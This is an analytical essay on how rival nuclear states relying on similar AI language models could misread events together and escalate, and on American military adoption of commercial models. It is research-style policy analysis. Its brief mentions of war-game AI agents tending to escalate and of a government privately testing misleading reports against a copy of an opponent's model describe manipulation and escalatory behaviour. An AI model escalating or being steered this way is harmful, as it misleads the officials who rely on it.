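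Bruce Blair, in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, drew on discussions with American and Russian experts, including Russian launch officers, and located the danger of inadvertent war in both superpowers' command systems. Launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles before the enemy's arrive, was a particular concern. Blair (2014) called the policy "accident-prone" and wrote that the Soviets followed the American lead in adopting it. In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), he wrote that incoming missiles would arrive in 12 to 30 minutes and that much of the decision process was quasi-automatic, like going to war by checklist. The National Security Archive has documented that successive American administrations kept the option of a prompt launch despite criticism from insiders.

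Bracken and Blair wrote about human organisations and older computers. The pessimists add that similar AI models could connect the two sides in another way. Two governments' tools could learn the same mistaken association even if the governments shared no equipment or data. There are two ways this could lead both governments to misread events.

### A trigger that both sides see

Both governments could misread a single event at the same time, but only if each mistook it for something the other had done. That rules out many of the obvious examples, such as a NATO exercise, which may alarm Moscow but which NATO knows is an exercise. Both could more plausibly misread an unexplained explosion at a disputed border, or a third country's missile launch in a region where both have forces. A false report of an attack could also spread through the news and social media that both sides' tools monitor.

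Rivals with similar models might also misread damage to satellites in the same way. In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled how the standard of evidence could change during high tension between the United States and Russia. They assume that a positive indication from one type of sensor would then be enough for a high-confidence threat assessment, and that losing a sensor to presumed hostile action would count as such an indication. If a solar storm disabled both countries' satellites during a crisis, similar models on each side might classify the loss as an attack.

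A third party might also deceive both sides. Schelling cites Arthur Lee Burns, who studied how a third party could provoke a war between two others through an act whose author was unclear. Similar models would make this easier, since a forged report that fooled a publicly available model would have a reasonable chance of fooling both governments' versions. The risk grows with the number of rivals. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes a shift from a nuclear order led by the United States and Russia to a more volatile one that includes China. Any one of these three states could be the source of confusion between the other two.

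The main objection is that rivals rarely see the same evidence. American satellites watch Russian missile fields and Russian radars watch for American missiles, so a fault or reflection that causes a false reading in one side's sensors usually doesn't affect the other's. According to RAND, an American research institute, both countries also use dual phenomenology, which means checking a warning with two different kinds of sensor. A false launch warning on both sides would therefore require errors in four sets of sensors, which similarity between language models would not cause.

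History mostly supports the objection. Geoffrey Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, counts four serious incidents since the late 1970s in which a warning system malfunctioned or misclassified something harmless. Each false alarm confronted either American leaders or their Soviet or Russian counterparts. In January 1995, a large weather rocket launched off Norway looked to Russian radars like the first phase of an American attack, and President Yeltsin said it prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to the Arms Control Association. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, ranks this and the 1983 alarm as the most prominent early-warning events on the Soviet and Russian side. Although the launch came from a third country, it confused only one of the rivals, because Washington had no reason to mistake a rocket off Norway for a Russian attack on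 the United States.

Even without a common trigger, both sides could have unrelated false alarms at the same time. In the 1980s, Linn Sennott wrote about whether overlapping false alarms within one warning system were a reason for concern. Barrett and colleagues, similarly to Sennott, treat an unresolved alarm during a crisis as a further sign of attack. A rough calculation can extend her question to two systems.

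Suppose that each side has two serious false alarms a year, about the American rate of threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and that each alarm takes ten minutes to resolve. The expected number of overlaps per year is the product of the two rates and the combined length of the two alarms:

2 × 2 × (20 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year) ≈ 0.00015

That is about one overlap every 6,600 years. If just one in a hundred of each side's alarms came from a trigger that also deceived the other side, a joint alarm would occur about once every 50 years. Almost all the danger of simultaneous launch warnings therefore comes from common causes, and the objection that such causes are rare is important.

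Intelligence warning is different because a mistaken belief can last for weeks. If each side has one such scare a year and it lasts two weeks, the scares will overlap by chance about once in 13 years. Common triggers would make overlaps more frequent, but the rate from chance alone is already much higher than it would be for brief false alarms. Common triggers are also easier to imagine here, since analysts on both sides use many of the same news reports and commercial satellite images.

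These rates are assumptions, and the one for the Soviet side is especially weak. Bracken noted that no information on Soviet false alarms was available and thought it reasonable to assume they resembled the American ones.

### An alert that looks like an attack

The objection about sensors does not apply if the misreadings happen one after the other. One side's model misinterprets a harmless event, and its government puts bombers on alert. The rival's sensors correctly detect the alert. Its analysts then have to judge why the bombers are on alert, and a similar model may make the same kind of mistake about the reason as the first model made about the original event.

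NICAP's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, a repost of a list by Alan Phillips, describes the next step. The second side takes its own precautions, and when the first side detects them, they seem to confirm the original false alarm. The sequence can continue even if every sensor works correctly, and by this stage each government has real evidence that the other is preparing for something.

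Rivals can alarm each other without having similar models. Two very different models could both overestimate threats, and people have alarmed each other without using any models. Similarity reduces the chance that one side will be easily alarmed while the other is calm.

Suppose that whenever one side raises its alert, the other side's tools recommend a matching increase with some fixed probability, and officials follow the recommendation. If that probability is 80% on both sides, there is a 41% chance of four successive increases, two by each side. If it is 20% for both, the chance is 0.16%. If it is 80% for one side and 20% for the other, the chance is about 2.6%, because the side at 20% usually does not match the other's increase.

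Suppose nobody knows in advance whether a model will be excitable or calm, and either is equally likely. If both sides use the same model, the average chance of reaching the fourth increase is about 21%. If they pick their models independently, it is about 12%, because half the time one side will have a calm model and the other an excitable one. Schelling's stability condition is based on the same reasoning. It multiplies the two sides' reactions, so a mild reaction on one side can offset a strong one on the other.

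The assumption that officials follow the recommendation matters a great deal. By Bracken's account, the 1978 exchange ended after one response from each side. The two models would also be doing different tasks, which makes matching errors less likely, as with the imagery and translation tools inside one state. The route is most plausible if the common flaw is general, such as a tendency to assume the worst about military movements. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) cites war-game simulations in which AI agents tended to escalate, though she calls such experiments limited and stylised.

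### Whether joint misreadings are worse than separate ones

When the two sides' errors are correlated, both sides err together more often but one side errs alone less often, as with two warning channels inside one state. Correlation therefore does not necessarily increase the danger.

Suppose each side misreads an event with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the errors themselves. (This differs from the ρ used earlier for hidden scores.) The chance that both misread is

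p² + ρp(1−p)

and the chance that at least one does is 2p minus that amount. With p at 1% and independent errors, both sides misread 0.01% of the time and at least one does 1.99% of the time. With ρ at 0.3, the chance that both misread rises to about 0.31%, while the chance that at least one does falls to about 1.69%. If one side has misread the event, the other has too in about 31% of cases, compared with 1% under independence.

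Accounting for the objection about sensors lowers these figures. If the two sides see the same evidence on only one occasion in ten, and their errors are independent on the other nine, the chance that both misread is about 0.04%, which is still four times what it would be if their errors were always independent.

Whether the trade is bad depends on how dangerous a joint misreading is compared with a one-sided one. Let the danger of a one-sided misreading be 1 and that of a joint one be k. The table gives the total expected danger per 100 occasions when each side's error rate is 1%.

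| Danger of a joint misreading (k) | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.08 | 4.46 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 32.09 |

Correlated errors make the world safer overall if a joint misreading is less than twice as dangerous as a one-sided one, and less safe if it is more than twice as dangerous. This threshold is the same for any error rate and any correlation. If a joint misreading is 10 times as dangerous, a correlation of 0.3 roughly doubles the overall danger, and at 100 times as dangerous, the same correlation multiplies it by almost 11.

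For missiles in flight, k is probably close to 1. If one government launches by mistake, the other will soon detect a real attack and may launch in return, so one misreading can end in much the same war as two. A calm rival would also have little time to explain itself. Bracken estimated that if the June 1980 alarm had gone a little further, the President would have had fourteen minutes to leave the White House and choose a response, and even less time to reach Moscow on the hotline.

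Schelling's first model also implies a low figure. Once one side's known chance of attacking passes the limit, both sides attack, whether the other side's own chance is zero or 100%. This result is not strong evidence, because the model assumes that both sides know these chances exactly, and a government that misreads an event does not announce its error.

The model with warning systems gives a k of 2 in its simplest form. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half of any rise in the other's. If an alarm adds one unit to one side's chance, the combined increase is two units once both sides have reacted to each other. If an alarm adds one unit to each side's chance, the combined increase is four. The joint alarm therefore does twice as much harm as a one-sided alarm, the same as two separate one-sided alarms.

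For k to be well above 2, there must be a threshold at which the two nuclear forces can absorb an error by one side but not errors by both. Bracken believed in roughly this kind of threshold. He thought that peacetime checks contained isolated failures, but that beyond a certain level of alert, information would flood headquarters and each side's precautions would push the other's alert higher. The crisis rules that Barrett and colleagues assume could have a similar effect, because they allow weaker evidence to count for more. However, the combined errors in Bracken's Suez example all happened on the Western side. They show that several false reports are more alarming than one, but only indirectly support a claim about two governments being wrong together.

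The best reason to expect a threshold is that a calm government can do a lot to reassure a frightened one. It can keep its forces still, explain an exercise or withdraw a submarine. If each government believes the other is about to attack, neither is likely to do these things, and each may dismiss the other's reassurances as deception. Reassurance takes hours or days to work, so the argument fits a slow crisis much better than a launch warning. Slow crises are also when governments would rely most on tools that summarise and interpret text.

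Even then, the size of k partly depends on how a one-sided misreading usually develops. If one side's mistaken alert nearly always frightens the other, most one-sided misreadings will become joint ones anyway, and starting with both sides alarmed would only remove one step. Confidence in surviving an attack also affects k, because a government that is sure it could retaliate after a first strike has less reason to act early, even if its tools and its rival's are both wrong.

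### The case that similarity steadies rivals

Optimists can start from the same theory. In Schelling's warning game, each side may understand the mechanics of the other's system but cannot reliably observe how much evidence the other demands. This makes it hard for them to agree to make their systems less sensitive. Satellites and radars are partly visible, but the instructions for interpreting their data are in people's heads or in secret documents.

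A government whose model resembled its rival's could use it to predict how the rival's model would interpret some of its actions. Before dispersing bombers, for example, it could describe the move to its own model from the rival's point of view. If the model classified the dispersal as preparation for a strike, the government could choose a different precaution or announce the move in advance. It could test the wording of a public warning in the same way. These tests would not work if the rival's model interpreted events very differently.

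Schelling thought it could be rational to pay for improvements to an opponent's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business. By the same logic, a state with a good model might want its rival to have one equally good at recognising a harmless exercise. But Schelling also warned that some technical improvements could lead both sides to set their systems to give more false alarms, so a better model would not necessarily make a rival calmer.

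A more ambitious argument is that similar models could help rivals cooperate. The choice of how much evidence to demand is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If the players are exact copies who receive the same information, whatever reasoning leads one to choose the selfish option will lead the other to choose it too. Either both cooperate or neither does, and a player who recognises this has a reason to cooperate. This idea fits Anwar and colleagues' remark that similar AI systems may cooperate more easily.

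In a crisis, two copies of one model might each advise restraint because each could expect the other to give the same advice. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound. Critics argue that the other side's choice does not depend causally on one's own, so the selfish option remains better. Even if the reasoning is sound, the copies would work for different governments and receive different information, and the people they advised could ignore them. The argument is much weaker for models that are only similar, since a small difference in training or instructions could change the advice.

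The optimists also claim that differences between rivals are themselves dangerous. Zatsepina argues that Russia and the West understand deterrence differently and that AI would probably amplify the difference. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, translates more accurately as "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence is mainly the threat of a response, while the Russian idea includes early or preventive action to hold an opponent back. The Russian idea also covers a wide range of military and non-military measures, from diplomatic signals to nuclear use.

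If Russia moved missiles early in a dispute to restrain NATO, a tool trained mainly on Western writing might treat the move as preparation for war, because in Western terms a state that wanted only to deter would have issued a threat and waited. A Russian tool might then misread the Western response. Both tools would be working as designed. Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate action looks escalatory to the other though nobody meant it to, and she distinguishes it from an accident or a technical failure.

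Zatsepina's analysis is conceptual. It makes no empirical claims about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions, and it doesn't compare similar models with different ones. It gives a good reason to want each side's analysts and tools to understand the other's doctrine, but a Western model could learn Russian doctrine without resembling the model that Russia uses. And if both governments used the same model, they would still have different doctrines. Zatsepina cites the complaint that Western analysts "mirror-image" Russian thinking, meaning they assume it works like their own. A shared model that reproduced this error could give both governments the same wrong account of Russian intentions.

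### Secret tuning and shared blind spots

The optimists' case depends on each government knowing roughly what the other's model will do. A government that adapts a public model for military use would almost certainly keep the details secret. It could fine-tune the model on classified reports, or instruct it to flag a threat on weaker evidence. Its rival might test a planned exercise on the public version, get a reassuring answer and go ahead, without knowing that the adapted version would raise an alarm. In that case, it would have been safer if the rival had known the models were different, because it would not have trusted the test.

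Schelling's problem of hidden decision criteria would therefore remain. A state could also hide its criteria in the model, and inspecting the computers would not reveal how officials planned to use the output. Schelling also pointed out that breaking an agreement about warning systems could lead directly to war, so neither side could count on penalties afterwards. Two rivals can still gain by making their warning systems less sensitive to each other, but each has less incentive to do so if it must also watch for an attack by a third nuclear state.

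Some governments do not want to be predictable. Russia's 2024 policy on nuclear deterrence, which Zatsepina quotes, emphasises keeping an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation. She also describes reflexive control, a Russian military concept of shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. This requires a detailed understanding of how the opponent processes information. With a copy of the opponent's model, a government could try thousands of misleading reports in private and use the one that worked best.

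Shared blind spots are a problem even if both governments are honest and neither has changed its model. A government that tests a planned move on its own model may learn that a rival's similar model would misread it. Such a test would not have helped with the Norwegian rocket or the swans over Turkey, because neither government planned them. Similarity is therefore more useful for preventing one side's deliberate precautions from alarming the other than for dealing with an event that surprises both.

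The test also does not show whether an interpretation is correct. Suppose a third country fires a missile during a crisis, and officials in one capital doubt their tools' conclusion that it was the start of a coordinated attack. They might ask the rival government what its analysts think. If the rival's tools have the same blind spot, its answer will repeat the mistake, and the officials may find it especially convincing because it comes from an adversary with its own satellites and intelligence service.

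## The case that warning systems would contain a shared model's errors

A language model's mistake can contribute to a nuclear war only if it reaches the people who decide whether to launch and they believe it. Sceptics doubt this is likely, because attack warning does not run on language models and the organisations in charge of it are slow to adopt new technology. One excellent model might also be safer than several mediocre ones. Most of the sceptics were responding to fears about AI in nuclear command generally, so applying their arguments to shared models requires a further inference.

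### Sensors, old software and trained officers

Nothing in the launch-warning chain, from satellites and radars to tracking software and officers on telephones, requires a language model. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a news report on a public debate about AI in nuclear command, describes some old-fashioned equipment and procedures. American systems used floppy disks until 2019, staff officers still enter information by hand or read it over secure telephones, and a launch order would begin with the President's spoken words.

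If every intelligence tool in a government shared a blind spot, the satellites and radars would still work, and so would dual phenomenology, because a bad translation cannot make a radar detect a missile. The AI now entering this part of the chain is also fairly narrow. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, and would probably share few errors with a tool that summarises intercepts. AI might also reduce false alarms by spotting sensor readings that suggest broken equipment.

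This separation may not last. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool would process sensor data and intelligence reports in one system, though it need not use a language model.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI assigned to combine all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one. A realistic simulation includes everything the sensors would show, so the AI would have needed other information to recognise the mistake. Lin's claim is probably too strong, because the satellites were working properly that day and an AI with its own feed from them would have had evidence against the simulation. The claim does hold for an AI that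 receives only what the contaminated computers pass on.

The more serious reply to the sceptics is that officers interpret an alarm in light of other information. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter the intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons systems around nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a huge number of other military systems feed or could feed into them. A summary that an officer reads at the start of a shift can change how the officer interprets sensor data, even though it has no effect on the sensors themselves.

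An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a satellite is 100 times as likely to report a launch during an attack as at other times. In a calm week, the officer thinks the chance of an attack at any given moment is one in a million. A launch report raises that to about one in 10,000, so the officer looks for a fault. But if a week of alarming summaries has convinced the officer that the chance is one in 100, the same report raises it to about one in two.

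If the radars show nothing, which would happen in only one real attack in 100, the frightened officer's estimate falls from 50% to about 1%. The second sensor corrects most of the error, provided that the officers wait for it. For an intercontinental missile, that may take several minutes after the satellite's report. The intelligence summaries therefore matter most during those minutes, or if the radar data are ambiguous. In 1983, a briefing that predicted a small opening strike might have weakened Petrov's doubt that a real attack would involve only five missiles.

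The architectural argument is strong for launch detection but much weaker for a mistaken fear that builds over weeks, because no radar can show that a rival is not planning an attack. A government could disperse its bombers because it believed its intelligence summaries, even if no sensor had raised an alarm.

### Why nuclear organisations are careful

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that many predictions of disaster assume militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want their systems to work, and leaders want to control escalation. The difficulty of fully validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Horowitz asks why a military would fully automate early warning.

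Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A government with submarines safely hidden at sea can wait for better information, while one that might lose its whole arsenal in the first half-hour has more to gain from speed, even if the faster system is less reliable. Horowitz thinks this could make automation more tempting for North Korea or even Pakistan, and it might explain Russian interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. He also suggests that autocrats might prefer algorithms to soldiers who could disobey.

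Horowitz treats all this as a question for future evidence. The caution he describes also depends on states feeling secure, and they might become less careful if AI made it much easier to find their submarines or mobile missiles. He doubts this will happen soon, because tracking a mobile launcher is not enough to destroy it and small drones have difficulty operating and communicating at sea.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp are more hopeful about nuclear AI than many writers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), they wrote that AI, if properly implemented, could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. In a follow-up for the same website, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they said nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, including on the cybersecurity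 of NC3, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

That is good news about the launch machinery, but language models are most useful in nuclear warning for intelligence analysis, where a shared error could also enter most easily. Institutional caution seems to depend on whether people think of a tool as nuclear. An organisation may test a missile-tracking program for years while one of its offices adopts a summariser as ordinary business software. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, Peters (2026), for example, warns against reducing human involvement in launch decisions but urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate.

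AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments will not delegate the decision to launch to AI. Political leaders dislike giving up important decisions, and in China one man holds the authority to launch. Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, because nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for nuclear decisions.

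These are good reasons to expect a human to make the decision, but pessimists about shared models mostly expect that too. The article argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. Forged images have already misled national leaders, and manoeuvring weapons that evade sensors leave less time to respond. Leaders under time pressure also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. If those ideas came from a mistaken summary, the error would still affect the decision even though a human made it.

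How well the human readers catch errors depends partly on how much they trust the tools. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. Excessive trust, or automation bias, is well documented outside nuclear command. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

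The second period could be safer in one respect. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust might protect against automation bias in detecting missile attacks. Institutional caution could therefore help even after an organisation adopts AI, as long as staff keep checking the original evidence.

### What human control does not guarantee

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the leaders "agreed" on this and that it was the first time the two countries had made the statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, would not call it an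 agreement in the transcript of ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, but he considered it an achievement to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting.

The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the work of informing it. This is narrower than the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that AI has to be used throughout the NC3 complex, including early warning, and that the restriction should apply to the decision to use the weapons. Shanahan notes that a draft of an American-led declaration on military AI called for human control over actions that inform nuclear decisions. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

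Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. This chain would technically meet even the broader promise to keep a human in the loop, because the leader still makes the decision. But the leader has no information except what the AI provides, and therefore has little basis for judging whether the recommendation is right.

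Adding advisers does not necessarily solve the problem. If they have all read only summaries from tools that run on the same model, the leader may hear the same mistake from each of them. Human control over the decision does not make the advice independent.

Shanahan recommends that national security leaders at least require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would help more if staff also named the model, since otherwise a leader could not tell whether two assessments used the same one. Rival governments would find it harder to check each other's use of AI. Lin considers any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command fundamentally unverifiable, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, and a determined government could disguise the code.

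### One excellent model or several weaker ones

A government might still think that sharing one model across its tools is the safest choice. If the best model makes far fewer errors than its competitors, replacing some copies with weaker models would introduce mistakes the best model would not have made. Testers could also concentrate on one system. When they found a fault, a single fix would cover every office, whereas a government with five models would have to look for the fault in each.

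This argument is stronger if different models tend to err together anyway. Suppose each of two mediocre models falsely reports preparations for war once in 100 cases. If their errors were independent, both would err together once in 10,000 cases, and a single model would have to be 100 times as accurate to match that. If one error in ten has a shared cause, both err together about once in 925 cases, and a single model needs to be only about nine times as accurate.

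Requiring the two mediocre models to agree would also nearly double the rate of missed preparations, whereas a better single model can reduce both kinds of error. But a government can use the better model and still have a linguist or a different model check its most important conclusions.

The model also has to be excellent at the right task, which is hard to establish. If a model makes no errors in n independent test cases, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without an error. That might be feasible for translation, since linguists can check the answers. But there have been far too few nuclear crises for such a test, and people still disagree about what the participants intended in some of them.

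Lin lists several conditions that make AI less risky in nuclear work, and one is a clear ground truth against which to check the output. He considers tasks such as determining intent inherently risky and less suited to AI. He also lists enough time for people to review the output and users who can carry on competently if the AI fails. An intelligence office may have enough time, but if all its tools use one model, taking that model offline for repairs could leave the office unable to do its work unless its staff have kept the skills to do it without AI.

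At the debate that Breaking Defense covered, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that faster analysis would give the President more time to decide. Scharre replied that nobody has training data for nuclear war. He worried most about a system that predicted accurately in peacetime, so that users came to trust it, then failed in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. Models have become better at handling unfamiliar problems since he spoke in January 2025, but the shortage of data remains. Testing one model more thoroughly in peacetime conditions would not remove this danger, and a long record of success could make it worse by increasing users' trust.

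Being able to fix a fault everywhere at once is an advantage, but someone has to find the fault first. Copies of one model would often make the same error, without the kind of disagreement that helped expose the false alarm of June 1980.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

The most accurate model is also not necessarily the best one for everyone to use. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved mathematically that when everyone adopts the same algorithm, their combined decisions can get worse even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. This can happen without an unusual shock or a sudden failure.

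In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy an algorithm's ranking. The human evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

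If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get an independent opinion, which might identify a strong candidate whom the algorithm had underrated. The algorithm's greater accuracy helps the firm that chooses first, but losing the second opinion hurts the other firm.

The theorem has two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The second firm to hire must also do better on average when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, since a less accurate competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the total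 quality of their hires would be higher if both used people.

The proof is short. Let U_A be the average value of the first firm's hire if it uses the algorithm, and U_H the value if it uses a person. For the second firm, U_AH is the value if the first firm used the algorithm and the second used a person, and U_AA and U_HH follow the same pattern. Increase the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two methods. Since each firm is equally likely to choose first or second, this means

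U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

The first condition ensures that the algorithm is more accurate than a person at this point. The left side is also the total value if both firms use the algorithm. If both used people, the total would be U_H + U_HH, which is higher because U_HH is larger than U_AH by the second condition. If the algorithm then becomes slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it, but the total is still lower than if both used people.

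In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In a small example using this model, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.8%.

| Methods | Average value of each firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use people | 1.242 |
| One uses the algorithm | 1.277 with the algorithm, 1.229 without |
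| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both end up slightly worse off than if neither had used it. This prisoner's dilemma holds only if the algorithm finds the best candidate between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm, and below it, a firm whose competitor already uses the algorithm does better with a person.

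The losses are often modest. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example in which welfare falls by about 4%, and another with three firms in which each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also construct cases in which the total value turns negative. But under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm has no effect of its own, and the most accurate ranking is always the best choice. A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), found a tight bound on the welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

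The hiring model applies only partly to nuclear warning. Its effect depends entirely on the second firm having to choose from whoever is left, because two firms cannot hire the same person. But two intelligence offices can both conclude that a rival is on an exercise without making either conclusion less useful, and both will be right if their shared model is right.

The comparison with hiring is closer when offices divide up scarce resources. Suppose two agencies can each photograph one more site today, and they avoid choosing the same one. If both use the same tool to rank the sites, they will photograph its first and second choices. If the tool has wrongly ranked an important missile base tenth, neither agency will look there. A separate ranking, even one slightly less accurate overall, might have put the base first. But the theorem is about average quality, while the main worry in nuclear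 warning is a rare error that several offices make together. The small average losses in the hiring examples can't be used to estimate how often such errors would happen or how much harm they would do.

The incentives carry over better. Buying the most accurate model available makes sense for an office's own work, but the office may not consider the loss to another office that relied on it for a second opinion. Competing firms have little reason to solve this problem for each other, but a government can order one of its offices to use a different model or a human analyst, even if that makes the office's own reports slightly less accurate.

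## Which models nuclear-armed states use, and how much they share

A government can order one of its offices to use a different model only if it knows which model each office already uses. The Pentagon had to find this out in 2026, when it banned Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It then took more than seven months to remove the company's products. The dispute produced court records, leaked memos and much press coverage, so outsiders now know more about the American military's use of language models than about any other military's.

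Nearly all of this evidence concerns intelligence analysis, planning and office work. No public source appears to report that any country uses a named language model in its launch-warning chain.

### American office work and intelligence

The most widely used American system, GenAI.mil, has little to do with nuclear warning. It is a portal where Pentagon staff use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). By then more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the portal, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. All three products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material, and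 ChatGPT's role there is mostly document work for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

For nearly nine months, then, anyone who used the portal to check a colleague's work was relying on the same developer's models as the colleague. Some offices now require staff to use AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official whose staff may not submit work until they have run it through AI at least once. The official meant this as training, but if everyone picks the same chatbot, every document also passes through the same system.

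Classified work is more relevant to nuclear warning, and it relied more on one developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* (Manson and Eastland, March 2026) reported that until recently Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later told reporters that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake.

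Much of that use went through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data. The software company Palantir operates it. Manson and Eastland describe Claude as one of several language models on Maven, which suggests that Michael's "solely" was a slight exaggeration. But their sources also said Claude had become central to American operations against Iran.

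A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports, finding patterns and summarising them (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). An analyst looking for signs that a rival was preparing a nuclear attack would do much the same, though the sources describe conventional war. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. The figure comes from a seller, but if it is even roughly right, far fewer people now read the underlying material and have a chance to notice a mistake in it.

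By October 2026 the Pentagon had several replacements for Anthropic's AI. Palantir's Shyam Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said users who build applications choose the model themselves.

That choice does not guarantee that offices will use different models. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. If most offices choose the favourite, the Pentagon could use one model for most of its intelligence summaries even with four suppliers on contract. Michael wanted several suppliers mainly because he worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors, whereas the reason that matters for warning is preventing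 shared errors. A department with his worry will tend to move everyone to whichever model is best at the time.

### The evidence closest to nuclear warning

The March 2026 order to remove Claude applied to all Pentagon systems and networks. CBS News says these include key systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Their inclusion is not evidence that they used Claude, because the order covered every system whether or not it used Claude.

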